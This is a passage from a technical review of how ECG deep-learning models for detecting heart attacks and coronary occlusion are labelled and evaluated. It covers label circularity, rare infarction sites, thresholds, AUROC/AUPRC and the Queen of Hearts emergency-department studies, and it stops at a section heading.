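In *ECG Classification on PTB-XL*, Mehdi and Drigh (2026) describe the infarction class as "acute or recent" infarction. Their network found 375 of the 553 infarctions in the test portion and missed 178, a sensitivity of 68%. They present this as detection of acute cardiac events. But if the test portion has the same mix as the whole dataset, about 29 of the 553 were acute or recent, 192 were older and 332 had no known stage. Few of the 178 misses can therefore be confirmed as emergencies, and the sensitivity for acute infarction could be well above or below 68%.

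If most infarctions in the training data are old ones, with their lasting Q waves, the network gets little training in recognizing the early signs of an occlusion.

Ibrahimi, Rivolta and Sassi (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Clinical Rule-Based and Deep Learning-Based Diagnosis*, tried to separate the stages. They counted stages I and I–II as acute and the later ones as chronic. About 60% of their infarction recordings had no stage, so for training they filled the gaps with the output of a rule-based algorithm, at half weight. They left these recordings out of the test. The network's sensitivity for acute infarction was 75%, but its F1 score was only 0.33. F1 combines sensitivity and PPV:

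F1 = 2 × PPV × sensitivity / (PPV + sensitivity)

The calculated PPV is about 21%, so roughly four in five "acute" flags were wrong by the dataset's own labels. The test set was a tenth of the data and can have included only about 20 acute tracings, so both figures are rough.

### Labels from machine and routine reports

Much larger collections are available if researchers accept routine hospital reports. *MIMIC-IV-ECG* (Gow, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) contains about 800,000 ECGs from nearly 160,000 patients at a Boston hospital, along with the statements that the ECG machines generated. Cardiologists also reported on just over 600,000 of the tracings, but the release contains only links to those reports, not their text.

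The machine statements are the easiest labels to use. A network trained on them learns to imitate a rule-based program, including its errors. If the program misses an occlusion because the ST segment rose by only half a millimetre, that tracing enters the training data labelled as free of infarction. The hospital's machines came from several manufacturers, including Philips and General Electric, so the rules behind the same label can also differ between tracings.

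Cardiologists' reports should be better than the machine's, but they are less complete and not always independent of it. *MS-ECG-FM* (2026) kept 490,780 of 623,566 cardiologists' reports. Some of the rest had no useful content, only a note, for example, that the ordering doctor had interpreted the ECG elsewhere. The paper also notes that a cardiologist may refer to the machine's report or ignore it. A doctor who starts from the machine's text may not add the findings it left out, and the label then looks like a human opinion.

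### Labels from discharge codes

After a hospital stay, staff record the patient's diagnoses as codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). Acute infarctions have codes beginning with I21, and an old infarction has a different code. *PACE-ECG* (2026), for example, identifies infarctions only by I21 and its equivalent in the previous edition, 410. The main advantage of these codes over a reading of the ECG is that they can include infarctions nobody saw on the tracing, because staff can base them on everything the doctors learned during the stay, including troponin and any angiogram.

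The main weakness of these codes is timing, because a code applies to a whole hospital stay and an ECG lasts ten seconds. Strodthoff, Lopez Alcaraz and Haverkamp (2023), in *Prospects for AI-Enhanced ECG as a Unified Screening Tool*, matched the Boston ECGs to codes by comparing recording times with admission and discharge times. If a patient admitted with a broken hip has a heart attack on the fourth day, the normal ECG from the first day gets an infarction label, and a network that correctly leaves it unflagged is counted as having missed an infarction. The recording times can also be wrong, since Gow and colleagues warn that most of the machines' clocks were not synchronised with any outside source.

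The diagnosis can also be wrong. Lee and colleagues describe how an occlusion can be recorded as an NSTEMI, or as no infarction, because nobody recognised it or did an angiogram. Bickmann, Plagwitz and colleagues (2025) note in *ExChanGeAI* that codes may not distinguish suspected from confirmed diagnoses.

Site codes have a further problem, because the ICD names the wall of the heart only for infarctions with ST elevation. I21.0 is an anterior STEMI and I21.1 an inferior one, while all NSTEMIs share a code that gives no site. Strodthoff and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.986 for I21.0. (AUROC is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one.) The score is excellent, but patients got this code partly because their ST segments were raised, which gave the network an obvious sign to detect. Anterior occlusions without ST elevation have a different code, so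 they aren't among the positive cases.

A high score for a code doesn't prove that the disease is visible on the ECG. The same network also predicted some codes for traffic accidents well. Networks can estimate age and sex from an ECG, so they can presumably predict some codes from the kind of patient who tends to get them.

Bickmann and colleagues trained a network to tell anterior from inferior infarction on most of PTB-XL, where the infarctions are mostly old, then tested it on ECGs with the acute codes I21.0 and I21.1. Its F1 score, averaged over anterior and inferior infarction, was 0.75 on the Boston data and 0.57 on 94 ECGs from an emergency department in Münster. Guessing would give about 0.5. The change from mostly old to acute infarctions may explain some of the errors, but the hospitals also had different equipment and patients, and the study can't separate these causes.

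### Labels from angiography and troponin

Labels based on both angiography and troponin come closest to what an emergency doctor needs to know. Some are still wrong because the artery reopened before angiography, or inconsistent because definitions of an occlusion differ.

Doctors decide who has an angiogram partly from the ECG, so a patient with an unremarkable tracing and a small rise in troponin may never have one. Researchers then have to exclude the patient or assume that there was no occlusion. Either way, the positives are likely to include too few of the occlusions that are hardest to see on an ECG, which makes the measured sensitivity too high. This bias is probably much smaller than with labels read from the tracing, since many patients without ST elevation do have angiograms.

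Some studies label each ECG by whether the patient had, or needed, a procedure to restore blood flow. This label is useful for planning, but it records a decision that doctors made after seeing the ECG.

### How circular labels inflate sensitivity

Suppose 100 patients in a dataset have an occlusion. A cardiologist reads their tracings, labels 60 as infarctions, and labels the other 40 as negatives because he or she recognises no infarction in them. If a network flags 54 of the 60, its sensitivity measured against the labels is 90%. If it flags none of the other 40, its sensitivity for occlusion is 54%.

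The network might flag some of those 40, so the general formula is

true sensitivity = L × M + (1 − L) × U

where L is the share of occlusions that the reader labelled, M is the measured sensitivity, and U is the share of unlabelled occlusions that the network flags. With L at 60% and M at 90%, the true figure could be anywhere from 54% to 94%. It is below the measured figure whenever U is below M. That is very likely, because the unlabelled tracings are the harder ones and because training penalises the network for flagging them.

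If the network does flag 10 of the 40, it finds 64 occlusions instead of 54. Its measured sensitivity stays at 90%, and the ten extra occlusions count as false positives, so it scores worse even though it detects more occlusions. A network that copied the STEMI criteria perfectly would score 100% against labels based on them, but with the pooled sensitivity from the earlier meta-analysis, it would find only 43.6% of occlusions.

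Readers can also label an infarction where there is none. If a network correctly finds no infarction in such an ECG, the result counts as a false negative and lowers its measured sensitivity. PTB-XL probably contains many such labels, given how it treats "cannot rule out". So a network with a measured sensitivity of 68% on PTB-XL could have a higher sensitivity for real infarctions.

Ibrahimi and colleagues argue that networks can adapt to noisy labels. This is plausible for random labeling errors, which partly cancel out over thousands of tracings. But this adaptation doesn't help with infarctions that every reader misses for the same reason, and neither does a larger dataset labeled the same way.

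### The 148 patients and 52 healthy controls

Many of the highest published sensitivities come from the PTB Diagnostic ECG Database, which is older and much smaller than PTB-XL. The two databases came from the same German project but share no recordings. Of the 88 studies listed by Lee and colleagues, 19 used the same 148 infarction patients and 52 healthy controls from the older database. At least ten more seem to have used some of those patients with the same 52 controls. Sixteen of the 19 studies reported a sensitivity, all between 92% and 100%.

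Telling heart attack patients from healthy volunteers is too easy a test, and doctors don't need software for it. In an emergency department, the people without an infarction also have chest pain, and many have a thickened ventricle, a bundle branch block or an old scar. A network can do well on the PTB set by detecting heart disease in general rather than infarction specifically. Such a network might flag most emergency patients who have any heart disease.

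The set is also very small. Even a network that raised no false alarms in the 52 controls could have an actual false-alarm rate of nearly 6%, which would mean more than 50 false alarms per 1,000 emergency patients with chest pain. Many of the studies cut the recordings into single heartbeats to get more examples, and one made 60,908 beats from the 200 people. If beats from the same person are in both the training and test data, the network can score well by recognising the person. Lee and colleagues warn that splitting the data by recording instead of by patient can inflate results in this way.

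Results are lower on more realistic patient groups. In a prospective Korean study of 8,493 emergency patients with chest pain, listed by Lee and colleagues, a network detected acute infarction with 77% sensitivity and 85% specificity. Results on PTB-XL show a similar contrast. Ibrahimi and colleagues compared infarctions only with healthy tracings and left out posterior infarctions and infarction patients with bundle branch block or a thickened ventricle. Their network had 89% sensitivity and 96% specificity. Mehdi and Drigh kept the other heart conditions in, and their network had 68% sensitivity and 92% specificity. The two networks and their thresholds also differed, so the choice of patients explains only part of the gap.

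## How rare labels, default cut-offs and average scores produce low sensitivity

The 68% sensitivity that Mehdi and Drigh reported on PTB-XL covers all infarction sites, from those common in the dataset to those almost absent from it. *Position* (Berger, Prakah-Asante and colleagues, 2026) reports the number of recordings for each site in the dataset's standard split. Networks learn from the training portion, developers choose settings on the validation portion, and the test portion provides the final score.

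| Site of infarction | Training | Validation | Test | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferior | 2,618 | 326 | 327 | 15.29% |
| Anterior | 2,466 | 306 | 306 | 14.39% |
| Lateral | 161 | 20 | 20 | 0.94% |
| Posterior | 13 | 2 | 2 | 0.08% |

"Lateral" here means the lateral wall alone.

### Why a rare label seldom scores 0.5

Multi-label networks usually learn by reducing the binary cross-entropy. For each label, p is the network's score, and y is 1 if the recording has the label and 0 if it does not:

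loss = −[y × ln p + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

If a recording has the lateral label, a score of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6 and a score of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.7. If it does not have the label, the same scores give losses of 0.01 and 0.7.

Suppose a network can't tell 100 tracings apart, and five of them have the label. The average loss is lowest when all 100 get a score of 0.05. Training therefore pushes each score towards the true probability of the label. Scores that match the true probabilities are called calibrated, although in real networks the match is only approximate.

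Many programs report a label when its score reaches 0.5. With calibrated scores, this means that the label must be more likely than not. How much evidence that takes depends on how common the label is, as the odds form of Bayes' rule shows:

odds after reading the ECG = odds before × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability of having the condition divided by the probability of not having it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the tracing's features are with the infarction than without it. Multiplying the odds before reading the tracing by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. In PTB-XL, the starting odds of the lateral label are about 1 to 105, so a tracing needs a likelihood ratio of about 105 to bring the score to 0.5. The ratio needed is about 6 for inferior or anterior infarction and about 1,250 for posterior infarction.

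If one tracing shows signs of inferior infarction and another shows signs of lateral infarction, each with a likelihood ratio of 30, the inferior label scores 0.84 and the lateral label 0.22 because the lateral label is rarer. At a cut-off of 0.5, the software reports only the inferior infarction, although the evidence for both is equally strong. The network has made no error. A cut-off of 0.5 is right for calibrated scores if a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, which is seldom true of heart attacks.

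Rarity can also make a label harder for a network to learn. A network that ignored the tracing and always gave the label's prevalence as its score would have an average loss of 0.43 for inferior infarction, but only 0.05 for lateral infarction. Perfect detection of lateral infarctions would therefore reduce the total loss by only an eighth as much as perfect detection of inferior ones. If the labels share most of the network's weights, the lateral label has little influence on those weights during training.

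### Weighting, resampling and separate thresholds

Class weighting multiplies the loss for positive examples by a factor w. For tracings with a true probability q, the score with the lowest loss is then

weighted score = wq / (wq + 1 − q)

This multiplies the odds by w. With w at 105, the positive and negative examples of lateral infarction have the same total weight. The tracing that scored 0.22 now scores 0.97, so the software reports it. But the score is no longer a probability, and a doctor who read it as 97% certainty would greatly overestimate the chance of infarction. Developers can recover the probability by dividing the odds by w.

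In theory, weighting has the same effect as lowering the threshold. A cut-off of 0.5 on these weighted scores flags the same tracings as a cut-off of 0.0094 on the unweighted ones. In practice, weighting can also change what a network learns, for better or worse. Berger and colleagues trained with and without balanced weights for each label and chose between settings by validation loss.

Resampling changes the data instead of the loss. Repeating each lateral recording 105 times has the same effect on the odds as weighting, but the training set still contains only 161 different lateral examples, which the network may memorise. Discarding negatives until the two groups are equal would leave 322 of about 17,000 training recordings. Both methods distort the scores as weighting does. In multi-label data they also change the prevalence of the other labels, because one recording can have several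 labels.

Setting a separate cut-off for each label doesn't change the scores, so calibrated scores stay calibrated. For example, the developers could use the highest cut-off that finds 16 of the 20 lateral infarctions in the validation data. But finding 16 of 20 is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 56% to 94%. For posterior infarction, they would have to set the cut-off using only two recordings.

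Another approach is to change the loss function. Li, Aguirre and colleagues (2024), in *An Electrocardiogram Foundation Model Built on over 10 Million Recordings*, did this for ECGFounder, a network with 150 labels. (They are not the Li and colleagues who simulated scars.) They argue that doctors seldom list every finding on a tracing, so a missing label is often an omission rather than a true negative. Cross-entropy heavily penalises a high score for a label that the doctor left out, and this drives scores towards 0. For labels marked absent, they replaced it with a loss that, apart from its sign, is

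(1.5 − p) × p²

At a score of 0.99, the slope of the cross-entropy for an absent label is 100, while that of this loss is 0.03. A confident score that contradicts the doctor's report therefore has almost no effect on training. Replacing cross-entropy with the new loss raised the average AUROC from 0.862 to 0.920 on the developers' own data and from 0.953 to 0.982 on a Brazilian dataset. However, the Brazilian labels are six rhythm and conduction findings, and neither average shows whether infarction detection improved. Scores from a model trained this way are also unlikely to be calibrated.

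### What AUROC and AUPRC measure

Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting AUROC, which depends only on how often positive recordings score higher than negative ones. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Halving every score would leave AUROC unchanged, but no score could then exceed the default cut-off of 0.5, so sensitivity at that cut-off would fall to about zero.

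AUROC can also look good for a rare label when the flags are nearly useless. The PTB-XL test set has about 2,100 recordings, of which 20 have the lateral label. With an AUROC of 0.90, a lateral infarction still ranks, on average, below about 210 recordings without the label.

AUPRC shows this problem. To calculate it, researchers lower the threshold step by step, plot PPV against sensitivity, and measure the area under the curve. The result is roughly the average PPV over all levels of sensitivity. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the prevalence, which is 0.15 for inferior infarction and 0.009 for lateral infarction.

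AUPRC depends on prevalence, so a network can separate cases well and still have a low AUPRC for a rare label. In PTB-XL, a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would have a PPV of 59% for inferior infarction but only 7% for lateral infarction, which is rarer. AUROC is therefore fairer for comparing infarction sites, while AUPRC better indicates what share of flags would be correct.

### Anterior and inferior labels do much better than lateral ones

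Berger and colleagues compared five published encoders, which are networks that turn an ECG into a list of numbers. All five had been trained on the 800,000 Boston ECGs described earlier, three of them using the text reports as well. The researchers kept each encoder fixed and trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, on its output for each PTB-XL label. For comparison, they did the same with an untrained encoder that had random weights.

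The tables give the results with 95% intervals. The researchers obtained these by bootstrapping the test set, drawing 1,000 new sets at random from its recordings, with repeats allowed.

| Encoder (AUROC) | Anterior, 306 cases | Inferior, 327 cases | Lateral, 20 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.89 (0.87–0.92) | 0.86 (0.84–0.88) | 0.82 (0.72–0.90) |
| CLOCS | 0.86 (0.83–0.88) | 0.67 (0.64–0.70) | 0.66 (0.54–0.77) |
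| KED | 0.95 (0.94–0.96) | 0.88 (0.86–0.90) | 0.76 (0.66–0.85) |
| HeartLang | 0.88 (0.86–0.90) | 0.75 (0.72–0.78) | 0.74 (0.66–0.83) |
| MERL | 0.96 (0.95–0.97) | 0.84 (0.82–0.86) | 0.74 (0.64–0.83) |
| D-BETA | 0.96 (0.94–0.97) | 0.90 (0.88–0.91) | 0.77 (0.70–0.84) |

| Encoder (AUPRC) | Anterior | Inferior | Lateral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.65 (0.59–0.70) | 0.56 (0.51–0.61) | 0.07 (0.03–0.13) |
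| CLOCS | 0.59 (0.54–0.65) | 0.30 (0.26–0.34) | 0.02 (0.01–0.03) |
| KED | 0.81 (0.77–0.85) | 0.60 (0.55–0.65) | 0.09 (0.02–0.20) |
| HeartLang | 0.55 (0.50–0.60) | 0.35 (0.31–0.40) | 0.04 (0.02–0.09) |
| MERL | 0.84 (0.81–0.87) | 0.54 (0.49–0.59) | 0.03 (0.02–0.04) |
| D-BETA | 0.83 (0.79–0.87) | 0.69 (0.65–0.73) | 0.03 (0.02–0.04) |

On this benchmark, models did much better on anterior and inferior labels than on lateral ones. The best AUPRC was 0.84 for anterior, 0.69 for inferior and 0.09 for lateral infarction. All five pre-trained encoders had a clearly higher AUROC for anterior than for lateral infarction. Only KED and D-BETA had a clearly higher AUROC for inferior than for lateral infarction, and CLOCS and HeartLang did about as badly on both.

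The untrained encoder had the highest AUROC for lateral infarction, but this is not a firm result, because its interval overlaps those of the other five and KED had a higher AUPRC. With 20 positives, a single lateral infarction at the very top of the ranking adds 0.05 to the AUPRC, so one or two recordings could account for the whole difference between KED and D-BETA.

*MS-ECG-FM* tests a newer encoder on the same three labels, with the same numbers of test cases. Its developers trained it on ECG reports and several other kinds of hospital report, including discharge summaries and chest X-ray reports.

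| Newer encoder | Anterior | Inferior | Lateral |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.971 | 0.946 | 0.914 |
| AUPRC | 0.884 | 0.791 | 0.095 |

These AUROCs are better at every site, and the gap between the sites is smaller. The AUPRC for lateral infarction is almost unchanged. The paper also includes an untrained encoder, which did worst on lateral infarction, with an AUROC of 0.727. The two untrained encoders had different designs, which may explain the contrast. When Berger and colleagues tried 36 more untrained encoders, one type of network averaged 0.86 over the diagnostic labels and the other 0.71.

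The newer encoder's results with fewer leads show how unstable the lateral figures are. Lead I alone gave an AUPRC of 0.100 for lateral infarction, against 0.021 for lead II, which fits the anatomy because lead I faces the lateral wall. But leads I, II, III and V2 together gave 0.158, higher than the 0.095 from all twelve. The twelve leads include those four, so the drop is probably due to chance or to overfitting, in which a classifier learns accidental features of its few training examples.

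### Rarity is only part of the explanation

Some labels are as rare as lateral infarction but score much better. In the Boston data, *MS-ECG-FM* reports an AUROC of 0.934 for the STEMI discharge codes, which apply to 1.0% of the test recordings. That is only slightly above the 0.914 for lateral infarction, but the AUPRC of 0.515 is more than five times as high. Prevalence can't explain this difference because it is almost the same for both labels.

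Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome, a disorder of electrical conduction, is even rarer in PTB-XL, with 64 training examples. MERL nevertheless reached an AUPRC of 0.62 for it in the tests by Berger and colleagues, although with eight test cases the interval runs from 0.31 to 0.90. The syndrome often produces a distinctive QRS complex, and a STEMI code generally requires raised ST segments, so some cases of each are obvious enough to rank above nearly all the negatives. An isolated lateral infarction seldom has such a clear sign, as the anatomy of the leads would suggest, and inconsistent labels may make it even harder to detect.

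Lowering the threshold will find more of the lateral cases, but with an AUPRC below 0.1, most of the extra flags will be false alarms. If the lateral cases were well separated from other ECGs but had low scores, a lower threshold would recover them with few false alarms.

The AUPRC also limits how many infarctions a cut-off of 0.5 can find. If the scores are calibrated, at least half of the recordings flagged at 0.5 or any higher threshold should have the label. The part of the curve up to that sensitivity therefore has a PPV of at least 0.5, which means that

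sensitivity at a cut-off of 0.5 ≤ 2 × AUPRC

For lateral infarction, the limit is 17% with KED and 19% with the newer encoder, or three to four of the 20 cases, and 5% with MERL, or one case. For anterior and inferior infarction, the best encoders have an AUPRC above 0.5, so the formula sets no limit. The calculation is rough because calibration is never perfect and there are only 20 cases. It does not apply to weighted scores.

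### Twenty lateral cases and two posterior ones

If a network detects 10 of the 20 lateral infarctions in the test set, its sensitivity is 50%, with a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 70%. Another network that detects 13 might be no better. For the 327 inferior infarctions, the same sensitivity would have an interval of about 45% to 55%. To measure a sensitivity near 50% to within ten percentage points, researchers would need almost 100 lateral infarctions. At the prevalence in PTB-XL, they would need a test set of more than 10,000 recordings, about five times the present one.

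The results for posterior infarction are based on only two positive recordings. MERL's AUROC was 0.995 (interval 0.988 to 1.000), the highest for any infarction site in the study, and KED's was 0.932. MERL's interval is narrow because both infarctions ranked near the top and the bootstrap could only resample those two. It doesn't indicate how MERL would have scored a third patient with posterior infarction.

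HeartLang's interval for the same label ran from 0.68 to 1.00, and D-BETA's from 0.60 to 0.99. In both cases, one of the two infarctions probably ranked near the top and the other far down the list. MERL's AUROC was near-perfect, but its AUPRC was only 0.24 because a handful of negatives ranked above the two positives.

### ECGFounder's scores of one and zero

Two of the tables published with ECGFounder give different sensitivities for lateral infarction because they describe different ECG readers. One reports an AUROC of 0.998 and a sensitivity of 1.000, and the other reports a sensitivity of 0.000.

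Li and colleagues took 523 recent ECGs, each from a different patient. Three cardiologists labelled them by consensus and removed any they could not agree on. Four other cardiologists then read the same ECGs, and the researchers compared their readings with the software's.

| Sensitivity | Listed positives | ECGFounder | Cardiologist 1 | Cardiologist 2 | Cardiologist 3 | Cardiologist 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
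| Anterior infarction | 2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Inferior infarction | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Lateral infarction | 2 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

Three of the four human readers scored zero for lateral infarction. Two of the four were trainees, so at least one of the experienced cardiologists also missed it.

The table lists two lateral infarctions, but there may have been only one. ECGFounder's specificity for this label was 0.998 and its F1 score was 0.667, which is what one true positive and one false alarm would give. Two true positives would need two false alarms to give the same F1 score, and that would lower the specificity to 0.996. Finding one infarction out of one is compatible with a true sensitivity from about 3% to 100%, so we can't tell from this comparison whether software or doctors are better at detecting lateral infarction.

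The software also has a sensitivity of 0 for anterior infarction in a supplementary table, but 1.000 in the main table. The cut-offs probably differed, since the specificity is 0.93 in the supplement and 0.906 in the main table. If only one patient had the infarction, the AUROC of 0.908 suggests that about 48 of the other patients scored higher. The main table's cut-off, with about 49 false alarms, would just find this patient, and the supplement's, with about 37, would not. This explanation is plausible but not certain, because the F1 score in the main table doesn't fit either one or two positive cases. When a label has only one or two cases, a small change in the cut-off can move the reported sensitivity from 100% to zero.

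Li and colleagues also tested ECGFounder on the whole of PTB-XL, where the numbers are large enough to be useful. The last column is calculated from the others.

| PTB-XL label | Positives | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anterior infarction | 360 | 0.635 | 81.6% | 44.7% | 2% |
| Anteroseptal infarction | 2,415 | 0.945 | 89.1% | 88.2% | 48% |
| Anterolateral infarction | 297 | 0.945 | 83.7% | 91.8% | 12% |
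| Inferior infarction | 2,726 | 0.851 | 82.5% | 73.2% | 31% |
| Lateral infarction | 1,066 | 0.916 | 81.9% | 85.9% | 23% |

Here the software found lateral infarctions about as often as inferior ones, and with fewer false alarms. The other PTB-XL results differ, but their labels cover different patients. Berger and colleagues counted only 201 lateral infarctions in the same dataset, so most of the 1,066 infarctions labelled lateral here must also involve another wall of the heart. Such infarctions are often larger and affect the signal in more leads.

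The anterior label has the opposite problem. The three anterior rows total 3,072 positives, close to the 3,078 in Berger and colleagues' anterior group. Anteroseptal infarctions probably account for most of that group's good results. For the 360 infarctions labelled simply "anterior", ECGFounder reached 82% sensitivity only by flagging more than half of the patients without the label. A model's results for an infarction site can therefore be good under one grouping of labels and poor under another.

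ECGFounder's source database also has 263,295 ECGs labelled as lateral infarction, about four times as many as for inferior infarction. Lateral infarctions are therefore scarce in PTB-XL partly because of how that dataset groups its codes. More training examples and a broader test group could each explain the better lateral result, and the study can't separate their effects.

Li and colleagues do not give a rule for choosing the cut-offs. Sensitivity is close to 82% for three of the five labels while specificity ranges from 45% to 86%, which suggests that they set a separate cut-off for each label. If they chose these cut-offs using the test data, the results are somewhat optimistic. Even so, the table illustrates how separate cut-offs can give sensitivity above 80% at every site, though with many false alarms.

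### How a macro-average hides a missed site

Papers on multi-label networks usually summarise their results as a macro-average, which is the plain mean of the scores for all labels. A label with two test cases therefore counts as much as one with 900. Berger and colleagues surveyed 28 methods for training ECG encoders and found that 25 had a macro-averaged AUROC as their main result. Ten had no results for individual labels, and 12 had no confidence intervals for their main results.

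A macro-average can hide poor performance on a single label. KED had the best macro-average AUROC on the 23 diagnostic labels of PTB-XL, at 0.920, although its AUROC for lateral infarction was 0.756. If KED had been no better than guessing at lateral infarction, its macro-average would have fallen only to 0.909, still the best of the six.

A macro-average can also make a chance difference on a rare label look like an advantage. MERL averaged 0.905 on the same labels and the untrained encoder averaged 0.834, a difference of 0.071. Posterior infarction, which has only two recordings, accounts for nearly 30% of that difference (0.021), because MERL scored 0.995 on it and the untrained encoder scored 0.521.

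Averaging over infarction labels alone is more informative, and *MS-ECG-FM* recommends grouping related conditions like this. Its figure of 0.944 for infarction is the mean of the anterior, inferior and lateral results. But this mean gives the 20 lateral infarctions as much weight as the 327 inferior ones, and it does not include the AUPRC of 0.095 for lateral infarction.

Such averages may not be comparable between papers. For MERL, *MS-ECG-FM* gives an average of 0.922 over the three sites, while Berger and colleagues' results average 0.848. This difference is about as large as the gaps between competing encoders. Both teams used published MERL weights and the same dataset, so the difference may come from how they prepared the recordings or trained the final classifier.

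The same concern applies to software that answers questions about an ECG in ordinary language. *MS-ECG-FM* describes these systems as early-stage and notes that they are built on a pre-trained encoder. If the encoder's output barely distinguishes lateral infarctions, a language model using that output may answer fluently and still miss them. A good average score for the encoder would not reveal this problem.

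Berger and colleagues recommend reporting AUROC and AUPRC with intervals for each label, and adding sensitivity, specificity and predictive values when the intended use is known. They also advise leaving out labels with too few test cases. In PTB-XL, 13 labels have fewer than ten test cases. Among the labels that describe waveform shape, removing the four rarest changed the top-ranked model from MERL to KED. Leaving out rare labels makes the averages steadier, but it also removes posterior infarction from the results, so anyone who needs a figure for it has to collect more cases.

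## How occlusion detectors perform in different groups of patients

A dedicated occlusion detector has only one label, so its sensitivity is not averaged with that of other labels. Even so, the main studies of Queen of Hearts report sensitivities from 52% to 94%. Much of the difference comes from which patients the researchers included, and some from the cut-off and the definition of an occlusion.

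The two highest figures come from patients for whom doctors had already called in the catheter laboratory team for an emergency angiogram (an "activation"). In *Performance of Artificial Intelligence–Powered ECG Analysis in Suspected ST-Segment Elevation Myocardial Infarction*, Sharkey, Herman and colleagues (2026) ran the software on the ECGs of 2,523 such patients in a US registry. In *An artificial intelligence model for electrocardiogram detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, Cooper, Genova and colleagues (2025) did the same for 304 activations at one Houston hospital.

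The next two studies included a broader range of patients. *International evaluation of an artificial intelligence–powered electrocardiogram model detecting acute coronary occlusion* (Herman, Meyers and colleagues, 2023) reports the developers' own test on 2,222 patients with a suspected acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or threatened heart attack). *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography algorithm for detection of occlusive myocardial infarction* (Nani, Donazzan and Engl, 2026) reports a prospective study from Bolzano in Italy, presented in March 2026, that enrolled 1,490 patients who had symptoms but no ST elevation.

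Lindow, Nyström and colleagues found the lowest figure when they tested the software on 24,511 consecutive chest-pain patients (*Improved Detection of Acute Coronary Occlusion Myocardial Infarction*).

In the table, "flow" is the TIMI grade that cardiologists give to the blood flow in the artery, from 0 (none) to 3 (normal).

| Study | Patients | What counted as an occlusion | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity |
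|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharkey and colleagues | 2,523 with an emergency angiogram, three US centres | Raised troponin and a culprit narrowing, whatever the flow | 82% | 93.8% | 79.7% |
| Cooper and colleagues | 304 activations, one US hospital | Culprit with flow 0–2, or flow 3 and very high troponin | 61% | 89.2% | 72.9% |
| Herman and colleagues | 2,222 with a suspected acute coronary syndrome, Europe and US | Culprit with flow 0–1, or flow 2–3 and an urgent procedure | 22% | 80.6% | 93.7% |
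| Nani and colleagues | 1,490 with symptoms but no ST elevation, one Italian hospital | Final diagnosis from troponin and, in 283 patients, angiography | 8% | 77% | 99% |
| Lindow and colleagues | 24,511 with chest pain, five Swedish emergency departments | Registry, troponin and review of angiograms | 1.9% | 52.0% | 99.0% |

Nani and colleagues describe their software as a certified, commercially available smartphone algorithm but do not name it. The description fits Queen of Hearts, but it could be another product.

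The specificity in the US registry comes from only 133 patients, who had neither raised troponin nor a culprit artery. Another 314 had raised troponin without a culprit artery, for example because of takotsubo syndrome, a sudden weakening of the heart muscle that can look like an infarction. The software flagged 193 of these 314 patients. Sharkey and colleagues left the whole group out of the calculation, and specificity would be 51% if it were included.

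### 24,511 patients in Swedish emergency departments

The Swedish study is the closest to everyday use in an emergency department because it included people with chest pain whether or not a doctor suspected an occlusion. Lindow and colleagues started with 26,545 patients who came in during 20 months of 2017 and 2018, then excluded 2,032 without a usable ECG and two with missing records. They analysed only the first ECG from each patient's first visit.

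When a Swedish ambulance crew records an ECG that shows a STEMI, the patient bypasses these departments and goes straight to the catheter laboratory or the coronary care unit. The study therefore lacks many of the occlusions that are easiest to recognise.

Before anyone ran the software, the researchers decided which of the 1,589 patients with an infarction had an occlusion:

- In 252 patients, the national angiography registry recorded an acute complete occlusion.
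- Another 170 had a significant narrowing that doctors treated, together with a troponin T of at least 1,000 ng/L.
- An emergency physician checked the remaining angiography reports for a culprit artery with flow grade 0 or 1. A cardiologist joined in when the report was unclear, and they looked at the films again if necessary.
- For patients without an angiogram, a troponin T of at least 1,000 ng/L counted as an occlusion, which added 25 cases.
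- Twenty-two patients died within three days without an angiogram, perhaps before their troponin had peaked. The researchers looked at their ECGs and classified 15 as occlusions.

This produced 467 occlusions. Only the last group's classification depended on the ECG, so the labels are almost free of the circularity found in PTB-XL. But more than a third of the occlusions were identified by high troponin and a treated narrowing, and some of those arteries may have been open when the ECG was recorded. Some occlusions were probably missed too, because the hospitals did not routinely measure troponin until it peaked. Queen of Hearts still had the highest sensitivity when the researchers tried other definitions, including one that counted only total occlusions.

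Powerful Medical then ran the software at a cut-off of 0.5, without knowing the diagnoses. The researchers compared it with three sets of rules, which a computer applied to the same ECGs. The approximate counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | Occlusions found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen of Hearts | 52% | 99% | 51% | 243 | 237 |
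| Extended STEMI criteria | 41% | 95% | 14% | about 190 | about 1,200 |
| Glasgow program | 32% | 98% | 26% | about 150 | about 420 |
| STEMI criteria | 23% | 98% | 17% | 107 | 506 |

The extended criteria also use inverted leads, so that the ST depression of a posterior infarction counts as elevation. They add the modified Sgarbossa rule for left bundle branch block and pacing, and a separate rule for a thickened left ventricle. These additions nearly doubled the sensitivity of the STEMI criteria but more than doubled the false alarms. Queen of Hearts detected more occlusions than any of the rules and raised the fewest false alarms. More than half of its false alarms (133 of 237) were in patients who had an infarction without an occlusion.

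The software missed 224 of the 467 occlusions. Seven of the missed occlusions met the STEMI criteria, including one in a 62-year-old man whose score was 0.49, just under the cut-off. Conditions that distort the ST segment made detection harder. AUROC was 0.90 overall but 0.82 in patients with left bundle branch block, pacing or a thickened ventricle. The published percentages imply that the software found only about 17 of the 56 occlusions in that group.

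The 23% for the STEMI criteria comes from automated measurements of the first ECG, which nobody re-read, so it is not the sensitivity of Swedish doctors. Lindow and colleagues acknowledge that automated programs tend to measure smaller ST shifts than people do. Doctors eventually diagnosed STEMI in 199 of the 467 patients, nearly twice as many as met the criteria on the first ECG. They may have used later ECGs, other signs on the tracing, or the angiogram.

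### How one detector can have several sensitivities

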